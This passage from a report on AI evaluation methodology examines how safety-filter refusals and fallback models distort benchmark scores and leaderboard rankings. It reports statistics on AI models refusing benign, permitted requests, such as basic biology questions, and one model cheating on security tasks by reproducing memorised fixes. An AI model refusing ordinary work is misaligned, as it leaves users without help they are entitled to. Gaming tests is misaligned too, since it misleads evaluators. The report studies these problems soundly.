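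Keller and colleagues did not design the method for refusals, but they found that chemistry questions were the hardest part of GPQA Diamond for the models they tested. Fable 5 refused about two-fifths of that benchmark in June, probably including many chemistry questions, so the questions it answered were probably easier than average. Its score of at least 89% on those questions may therefore somewhat overstate its ability. The question writers' difficulty labels would not help an evaluator correct for this, because they were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models.

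All these methods work poorly when refusals cover a whole subject. Suppose the filter blocks all 40 biology questions instead of 30. The no-assumption range widens to between 54% and 94%. Matching compares the two models on physics alone, and weighting has no biology score to work with. The difficulty model still gives about 82%, even though Model G has now answered no biology questions, because it assumes that an advantage in physics carries over to biology. NIST notes that models of this kind offer some ways to check their assumptions, but no check can test this one, because it concerns only missing answers. For a family whose filter blocks a whole subject, an honest estimate is either the full range or a result from an unfiltered version.

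### The route of access

The size of these ranges depends heavily on the provider. Weidener and colleagues analysed 12,684 responses from 18 models. After adjusting for the type of task and the level of risk, they found that the odds of refusal were 21 times higher for Anthropic's models than for the others. The ratio of refusal rates was smaller. Anthropic's models refused 43.8% of the benign prompts, about 3.4 times the 12.9% that the others refused. The gap was widest on the borderline prompts, where Anthropic's models refused 93.1% and the others 16.5%.

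The figure of 21 is also less precise than you'd expect from the number of responses. If the calculation allows only for similarities between responses to the same prompt, the 95% confidence interval is 14.6 to 30.3. Allowing for similarities between responses from the same model widens it to between 5.7 and 77.6. The wider interval is the better guide because the comparison is between four Anthropic models and 14 others, though even its lower end is a large difference.

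The effect depends more on which company made a model than on which country it came from. American and Asian models showed no detectable difference in refusal rates on benign prompts, though the test could easily have missed a moderate one. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, refused more than any Claude model.

Weidener and colleagues attribute the effect more to Anthropic's access path (everything between the user and the answer, including filters) than to the model's weights. Their main evidence is that 99.8% of the Anthropic refusals carried the same reason label, "safety_policy", which suggests a few standard responses instead of case-by-case judgment. But the labels are uniform partly because the researchers assigned this one automatically to replies that Amazon's cloud service had marked as filtered. On the separate set of plainly dangerous prompts, every Anthropic refusal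 was a filtered response, which does point to something outside the model.

If the access path is responsible for the refusals, a ranking of "Claude" and "GPT" on biology partly measures the companies' filters. The results also may not hold for someone who uses the same model through another route, such as a vetted laboratory whose access has looser safeguards.

### Trends within a family

A trend line across a model family's releases is valid only if the scores measure the same thing each time. Claude Opus 4.6 refused 33.3% of RefusalBench's benign prompts, and Opus 4.7 refused 76.6%. RefusalBench does not grade correctness, but if both models correctly completed 90% of the tasks they attempted and refusals counted as errors, the family's score would fall from 60% to 21% in one release with no loss of capability. Better capability could not have prevented the fall, because Opus 4.7 would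 score at most 23.4% even if all its answers were right.

Refusals can also push a large model below a small one of the same generation. GPT-5.5 refused 57.9% of the benign prompts, while the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini refused 4.3%. GPT-5.5 could therefore score no more than 42.1%, and GPT-5.4 Mini would outscore it by getting 44% of the tasks it answered right. Someone who saw only the scores might conclude that OpenAI's larger models were no better at biology than its small ones.

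Refusals could even make a sound benchmark look defective. In *Benchmark²*, Qian, Huang and colleagues (2026) propose a quality check that counts how often a stronger model fails a question that a weaker model in the same family gets right. They treat many such inversions as a sign of faulty questions. They convert the inversion rate into a score, e<sup>−12 × rate</sup>, and consider a score above 0.6 good and one below 0.4 a sign of serious problems. They tested the check on families such as Llama and Qwen, ordered by size, and did not consider safety filters.

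The published MedQA counts show how their formula could go wrong. On at least 215 of the 1,273 questions, Opus 4.8 was right and Fable 5 was marked wrong. That is an inversion rate of about 17%, so the formula would give MedQA a score of at most 0.13 for this pair. If only the 36 questions that Fable 5 answered wrongly counted against it, the score would be at least 0.71. Someone who used the check to prune a benchmark would throw out the questions that Fable 5's filter blocked without having found any fault in them.

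A trend across versions is more trustworthy when the analyst uses only questions that every version answered. But the strictest version then determines which questions remain. If it refused every question on a subject, the trend doesn't measure progress on that subject.

### Filtered services and open-weight models

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without the developer's external filters, so ranking one against a filtered service compares a model alone with a model plus its safeguards. If refusals count as errors and the open model answers every question, a higher score for the filtered model is good evidence that it is more capable, as on MedXpertQA Text. A higher score for the open model could be due to greater capability or to the filtered model's refusals. The filtered model's lead is weaker evidence under fallback, where a substitute model answers the refused questions,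 because those answers can raise the filtered model's score as well as lower it.

The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which is part of NIST, tested Moonshot's open-weight model Kimi K3. The results appear in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The Decoder reports that the model's safeguards did not block exploit development, yet it trailed the leading American models by a wide margin. The American models averaged 76.2% on ExploitBench, which uses 41 vulnerabilities in Chrome's JavaScript engine. This gap is more reliable because Kimi K3's own refusals cannot explain its lower score. If any refusals by the American models were counted as failures, the true gap is larger than the measured one.

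Close results need more care. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* gives 65.7% for the newer Kimi K3.1 Pro on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, and 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5. If filters had stopped Opus 5.5 on 5% of the tasks and those tasks scored zero, its score without the filters could be between 66.4% and 71.4%. Kimi, an open model, would then be 0.7 to 5.7 points behind, and the size of that gap matters when judging how quickly open models are catching up. Maier (2026) adds in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot took its competitors' scores from public leaderboards, the companies' own documents and its own runs, so the filters may not have been the same from one test to the next.

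### How an index chooses which family loses

In an index, each test's missing answers count in proportion to the test's weight. If an index averages ten tests equally, and a model refuses 40% of one test and 1% of each of the others, the no-assumption range for its total is (40 + 9 × 1)/10, or 4.9 points wide. A three-point lead over that model might then not show which model is more capable, even though the lower-ranked model answered 95% of the questions.

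How much refusals lower each model family's rank also depends on which tests the index includes. GPT-5.5 refused 97% of RefusalBench's requests to write code for biological data, but 57% of its requests to predict protein structures. The Claude models Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 refused only 47% to 48% of the coding requests, but 70% to 100% of most kinds of design request. More biological coding in an index would therefore push GPT-5.5 down, while more protein design would push the Claude models down, although either index could be labelled "biology". Adding more questions of the same kind would make the index more precise without removing this bias.

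### Low scores that refusals do not explain

A filtered model can do poorly for reasons other than its filters. The day after Fable 5's release, the software security company Endor Labs published a test of the model on 200 tasks that involved fixing vulnerabilities in real code. *Claude Fable 5* (Compagna, 2026) reports that the model finished in the middle of the company's leaderboard. Its code worked in 59.8% of tasks and was also secure in 19.0%. Endor Labs inspected the conversations and found no safety refusals.

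With a refusal rate of zero, the no-assumption range shrinks to a single point, so the score needs no adjustment. However, Endor Labs ran Fable 5 in Claude Code, and the company could have missed some switches to Opus 4.8 if it read the conversations but not the log entries that record them.

Endor Labs attributed the result partly to timeouts. Fable 5 exceeded the 40-minute limit on 15 tasks, more than any other combination of model and software the company had tested, probably because it reasoned at length. These technical failures also leave answers missing. Four of the 15 unfinished attempts still passed the functional tests, and two of those also passed the security tests. More time could have added at most 11 functional and 13 security passes, or about six or seven percentage points on each measure. That would have raised the security score to only about 26%.

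Endor Labs also confirmed cheating on 38 tasks. In 33 of them, Fable 5 reproduced a published fix that it had evidently seen in training. Such passes raise a score without showing skill at repair, so the company also calculated results that excluded them. All these results predate the stricter cybersecurity filter Anthropic added in July, and a later run of the same tasks might have produced refusals.

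Safety measures can also reduce capability itself. Moonshot found that Kimi K3.1 Pro had become better at hacking as its training grew, although nobody had trained it to hack. According to Maier, Moonshot traced this to security material in two stages of training, removed it from both, and kept the general coding tasks. Moonshot then compared the released model with a version trained with the security material left in. Each model had up to three attempts at writing working exploits for recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel.

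| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cuts | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |

Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the scores for DeepSeek's model and Kimi K3, both measured by Moonshot. Cutting Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking skills moved it from above DeepSeek's model to below it. A filter can have the same effect, but here the lower rank is accurate for the released model. Kimi K3.1 Pro attempts the tasks and fails more of them, so changing the route would not recover the lost points, and neither matching nor weighting should remove the gap.

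The size of the loss is uncertain. All four scores fit a test of 21 tasks, with 19, 18, 17 and 7 solved, although a multiple of 21 would fit equally well. If there were only 21, the cuts lowered the model's score by two tasks, and chance could easily produce a difference that small. The model would still have solved ten more tasks than Kimi K3, so the family became much better at writing exploits even with the material removed.

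The version without the cuts also shows that Moonshot can train a stronger model than the one it released. A leaderboard of released models would not show this, and neither would a count of refusals, because the released model might not refuse any requests.

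## Reporting refusals separately from errors

Evaluators can adjust for refusals only if they know which questions a model refused, and test software can lose that information. PeerRank is a benchmark from Caura, an AI governance company, in which models write questions, answer them and grade one another's answers blind. Caura's article *Fable 5 out-fights every rival on the board* (2026) covers two July 2026 runs. In the first, the software logged all 110 of Fable 5's calls as successful, even though some responses were empty. When Caura later sent those questions again, Fable 5 refused four, all on basic biology, such as the difference between DNA and RNA. It answered the control questions about chemistry. The API gave no policy category for the refusals, so Caura could not confirm which filter had caused them.

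In the second run, with ten models and 200 questions, the software counted six blank answers from Fable 5. But it still logged those calls as successes, and its averages included the grades of around 1 out of 10 that the other models had given the blanks.

| Model | Average grade | Head-to-head matchups won |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.48 | 65.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 8.44 | 63.7% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 8.35 | 67.1% |
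| GPT-5 mini | 8.33 | 61.1% |

Fable 5 won the largest share of its matchups but came third on average grade. A blank counts as one loss in a matchup, the same as a narrowly weaker answer, but it lowers the grade for that question by about eight points out of ten. Without the six blanks, each graded 1, Fable 5's average would rise from 8.35 to (200 × 8.35 − 6 × 1)/194, or 8.58. If Opus 4.8 scored about as well on those six questions as on factual questions in general (9.24), excluding them would lower its average to 8.46.

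Fable 5 would then lead by 0.12 points instead of trailing by 0.13. Both gaps are small, because the spread of grades implies a standard error of up to 0.16 points for Fable 5's average. Caura says Fable 5 would have finished first if not for the refusals. The arithmetic is consistent with this, but a new set of questions could easily reverse the order again. Caura also predicts that Fable 5 would have finished first if it had fallen back to Opus 4.8, but Caura has not tested this.

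The blanks affected other parts of the analysis too. Fable 5 averaged 7.76 on questions it had written itself and 8.41 on the rest, and no other model showed such a disadvantage. The averages imply that it wrote about 20 of the 200 questions. If two of the six blanks fell among those 20, they would explain most of the gap.

Caura has not confirmed that all six blanks were biology refusals. A DeepSeek model had three blanks in the same column that could just as well be technical failures, so blanks cannot yet be counted as refusals.

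### Recording what happened to each question

Evaluators should write down the claim a test will support before running it. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of claim: what a model can do under favourable conditions, how well its safeguards hold, and how models compare under equal conditions. The meaning of a refusal depends on the claim. It is the result being measured in a safeguard test, but in a capability test it hides whether the model could have done the task. A claim about deployability should be tested with the settings a customer would use, with fallback enabled only if the customer would enable it.

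For each question, the evaluator needs to save the reply, the stop reason, the policy category, the name of the model that answered and the number of retries. Inspect, the evaluation software from UK AISI, records most of this automatically. It marks a refusal with the stop reason "content_filter" and keeps the category. If a fallback model answers, Inspect saves its name along with the requested model's, and counts the fallbacks for each task.

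Anthropic's API does not report the category of a refusal when a fallback model goes on to answer. An evaluator who wants to know why a model refused should run the test without fallback first. If the test consists of separate questions, the evaluator can then send only the refused ones to the fallback model and calculate all three scores from the same run. A long agent task needs a second full run with fallback on, because the fallback model would take over partway through.

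Inspect's fallback total for a task also includes any fallbacks by the AI model that grades the answers. If the same model takes the test and grades it, the total combines its fallbacks from both roles. When an evaluator uses Claude through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services, Inspect gives a warning and ignores the fallback setting. The same command could therefore produce a blended score on Anthropic's API, while on Amazon's it could produce a score that counts refusals as errors.

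Inspect also has a fail-on-refusal option, which turns each refusal into an error labelled with the model, its role and the policy category. By default, the first error stops the evaluation. This is useful in a short trial run because it reveals the problem before the evaluator pays for thousands of blocked questions. In the full run, the evaluator should also set no-fail-on-error, which records the failed task and continues.

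Retries can change the refusal rate considerably, so the rate is hard to interpret without the number of retries. One of Inspect's standard agents does not retry a refused request, while another retries it three times. If a filter blocks a certain request half the time, the first agent fails on it 50% of the time. The second fails only if the filter blocks all four attempts, which happens about 6% of the time (0.5⁴).

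### Checking the labels by hand

Software can use these records to sort most replies into the five outcomes. The exceptions are replies in which the model declines in its own words. These count as safety refusals or abstentions, depending on the reason given.

Software can first sort these replies by searching for phrases such as "I can't", but the results need checking. In *Refusal Is Not Scored*, Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026) studied how refusals affect tests for social bias. They collected 720 replies from three small open-weight models to prompts about Americans and North Koreans with various mental health conditions. Their software flagged a reply as a refusal if it contained one of three common phrases or had fewer than 50 characters.

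In the first half of the data, the software flagged 67 replies as refusals, and the researchers confirmed 63 when they read them. In the second half, the original search missed 20 refusals because they contained "can't" with a curly apostrophe instead of a straight one. All 20 were replies to prompts about North Koreans. Without them, Llama 3.1, the only model that refused anything, seemed to refuse those prompts 1.15 times as often as prompts about Americans. Including them raised the ratio to 1.76.

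An evaluator should also read a random sample of the unflagged replies, because reading only the flagged ones would not have revealed the apostrophe problem. If a sample of 300 contains no missed refusals, the 95% confidence limit still allows for missed refusals in up to about 1% of unflagged replies. That is precise enough for a test on which a model refused a fifth of the questions, but the evaluator would need a larger sample for an easy test where a 1% refusal rate can reverse the order of two models.

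Some replies fall between refusals and ordinary answers. In the first half of the data, 36 of the 297 replies counted as answers opened with a disclaimer about being an AI. Kashif and colleagues recommend recording such replies as a separate category. On a capability test, the grader can still score the answer that follows the disclaimer.

An AI model can separate refusals from errors in place of a phrase search. *Best Practice*, a July 2026 document from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends checking the model's labels against human labels on a representative sample. The network's members include the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and the European Union.

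### Repeat runs and a specimen table

The network also recommends running each question several times, because a model's output can vary even at a temperature of zero, the setting meant to remove randomness. Repeat runs show which refusals are consistent. If a filter blocks a question half the time, five runs have a 97% chance of producing at least one answer. The runs should be close together because a developer can change a filter at any time, as Anthropic did between Mercor's two tests of Fable 5.

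The table below uses invented numbers to show what an evaluator could publish. Two models each take a 1,000-question test five times, for 5,000 attempts per model. The test has 400 biology questions, 300 chemistry questions and 300 physics questions.

| | Model K | Model L |
|---|---|---|
| Test dates | November 2–3, 2026 | November 2–3, 2026 |
| Access and safeguards | Developer's API, default filters | Developer's API, default filters |
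| Retries after a refusal | None | None |
| Correct answers | 3,600 | 3,850 |
| Wrong answers | 400 | 950 |
| Safety refusals | 800 | 50 |
| Abstentions | 150 | 100 |
| Technical failures | 50 | 50 |
| Refusals in biology, chemistry and physics | 700, 100 and 0 | 50, 0 and 0 |
| Questions refused in all five runs | 125 | 10 |
| Refusals-as-errors score | 72.0% | 77.0% |
| Answered-only score | 90.0% | 80.2% |
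| Blended score | 84.0% (substitute: Model M) | No fallback available |
| Score on the 800 questions that neither model refused | 86.0% | 80.0% |
| Possible range with filters off | 72% to 88% | 77% to 78% |
| Standard error of the refusals-as-errors score | 1.4 points | 1.3 points |

Model M correctly answered 600 of the 800 attempts that Model K refused, so the blended score is (3,600 + 600)/5,000, or 84%. Each model's range with filters off is its no-assumption range.

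Different readers can use different rows. A physics laboratory can ignore the refusals, because neither model refused any physics questions. A biology laboratory without a fallback would find that Model K refused 35% of the biology questions. Someone comparing the models' capabilities would start with the 800 shared questions, on which Model K leads by six points.

The evaluator also has to say how it counts abstentions. The answered-only score here excludes both abstentions and refusals. Counting abstentions as failures, while still excluding refusals, lowers Model K's score from 90.0% to 86.7% and Model L's from 80.2% to 78.6%. Readers can make this adjustment themselves if the report gives separate counts.

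### Which score should set the rank

Model L leads the specimen table if refusals count as errors, and Model K leads on the shared questions. A leaderboard can sort by only one column at a time, so whoever publishes it has to choose which of these scores determines the ranking.

The argument for counting refusals as errors is that a user whose request is blocked gets nothing, however good the answer might have been. A developer can't raise this score by refusing more, and only the named model's answers earn marks. The main objection is that the score gives developers a reason to weaken their safeguards. Most capability tests contain no requests that a model ought to refuse, so a developer loses marks for every false alarm and gains none for stopping a dangerous request. Loosening the filter could be the quickest way to climb a biology leaderboard. Readers can also easily mistake the score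 for a measure of ability, as with Fable 5's 94th place on GPQA Diamond.

The answered-only score measures capability more closely and does not penalise caution, but it rewards a model for refusing hard questions. Suppose a model gets 90% of 50 easy questions right and 50% of 50 hard ones. It scores 70% if it answers everything and 90% if it refuses all the hard questions. A model that answered one question correctly and refused the rest would score 100%. Refusing a question raises the expected score whenever the model's chance of getting it right is below its average on the other questions it answers.

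Refusals can raise a model's answered-only score even if the developer doesn't intend it, because a filter aimed at specialised biology will tend to remove specialised questions, which are often the hard ones. A leaderboard could limit the problem by requiring models to answer at least 90% of the questions, but a model with an answered-only score of 90% could still have got as little as 81% of the whole test right.

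Kashif and colleagues found another problem with leaving refusals out. In the first half of their data, Llama 3.1 refused 43 of 60 prompts about North Koreans and 20 of 60 about Americans. A bias score based only on completed answers would not reflect that difference. Scoring the refusals too did not help, because most of the seven scoring tools either rated a polite refusal as unbiased or flagged nearly every reply. On one tool, which looks for biased words, the apparent bias against North Koreans fell when the refusals were included. The researchers therefore recommend publishing the refusal rate for each group beside the score on completed answers. The same approach would work for a science test, with a refusal rate for each subject.

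The blended score is useful to customers who have fallback turned on, but a model that refused every question would get the same score as its fallback model. A developer with a strong older model could therefore get a high rank for a new model that answered no questions, an advantage that a developer with only one good model would not have.

The remaining option is to publish several scores side by side, as Vals AI did for Fable 5. This serves readers with different needs, but the table still needs an order, and many people will look only at the top. Companies can also quote whichever score suits them. Model K's developer would advertise 90%, and Model L's would point out that its model came first when refusals counted against the score. Leaderboard operators can reduce this by choosing a main score before testing and applying it to every model, but they can't control what companies advertise.

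For a general leaderboard of released products, the refusals-as-errors score is the best choice for ranking models, provided that the refusal rate and the score on shared questions appear beside it. It is the only one of the three scores that both excludes other models' answers and can't be raised by refusing. It may understate a model's capability, but it can't overstate it. The incentive to weaken safeguards is a real drawback, which a leaderboard could offset by also showing how often each model refuses requests that are actually dangerous.

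A leaderboard that says it ranks capability should use the shared questions rather than the blended score, or test an unfiltered version of each model if the developer provides one. The blended score is the relevant one for a company that will always have fallback on.

### What existing guidance asks for

Several organisations have published guidance on reporting AI evaluations that covers some of the steps above, but none of it settles how to count refusals.

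*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) contains the most specific request for a count of refusals. It proposes a standard for how developers report tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities. At a minimum, a report must state which safeguards were active during each test. For full credit, it should also disclose how far refusals affected the results, where this applies, for example "by stating the number of items on which refusals occurred".

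A developer can therefore meet the minimum without giving any number. McCaslin and colleagues' sample text for this criterion mentions "a high refusal rate" without giving a figure. Under the standard, a developer should also report results under different levels of safeguards or state that it did not test this. The standard has no rule for scoring a refused question.

Developers' reports from before the standard left out much of this detail. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, checked the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro against STREAM. All three reports failed to meet the same seven criteria, including the one requiring full details of how the developer drew out the model's abilities. The researchers chose these reports partly because they were among the most detailed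 available, so typical practice was probably worse.

In January 2026, NIST released NIST AI 800-2, a draft of voluntary practices for automated benchmark tests of language models, and invited comments until March 31. The announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, describes practices for choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results, but it does not mention refusals.

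OpenAI's playbook, published on May 29, 2026, says in a short section on refusals that reports should explain whether refusals were part of the results and, if so, "how many samples were compromised because of them". STREAM covers only chemistry and biology and asks for the count only for full credit, but the playbook has neither restriction. It also asks evaluators to list the safeguards they tested with and to say how confirmed refusals affected the scoring or interpretation.

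The word "compromised" describes a refusal better in a capability test, where it spoils the measurement, than in a test of deployability, where it is part of what the customer experiences. OpenAI groups refusals with other problems that can distort a score, such as cheating and leaked test questions. It does not say whether a refused sample should stay in the total, or which score should determine a rank.

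Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, come closest to asking for the five outcomes. They reviewed 52 papers on evaluation practice and drew up a long checklist. In it, they ask how evaluators classify "refusals, malformed outputs, partial answers, or parser failures" (a parser failure happens when the test software can't find the answer in a reply) and how the tested model differed from the one customers use. They do not specify which categories to use, how to score them or whether to publish a count for each.

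The same researchers built a tool that checks published results for missing information. To assess reproducibility, it checks for settings such as the temperature and maximum reply length, but not for anything about refusals. Of about 50,000 combinations of model, benchmark and score, 96.5% lacked at least one of the settings it checks for. If evaluators rarely publish the temperature, which is a single number, they are unlikely to publish refusals question by question unless leaderboards require it.

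The International Network's document defines refusals as cases in which models decline tasks "due to safeguards", which keeps them separate from abstentions. It calls for evaluators to document whether safeguards were on or off and to justify the choice. It also recommends reading transcripts, especially of failed runs, for "subtle refusal behaviours" and sorting failures into categories. For tests of a model's upper limit, it recommends adjusting the prompts to reduce refusals, using questions that aren't in the final test. That may help when the model itself is declining, but a new prompt prevented few of Fable 5's refusals on RareBench.

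The International Network acknowledges in a footnote that there is no robust way to avoid unintended refusals. It has no rule for counting or scoring them, and it treats refusal testing and the interpretation of results as outside the document's scope.

None of these requests about refusals mentions fallback models. An evaluator who tested Fable 5 with fallback on could accurately report that refusals left no question unanswered, even if Opus 4.8 had answered two-fifths of the test.
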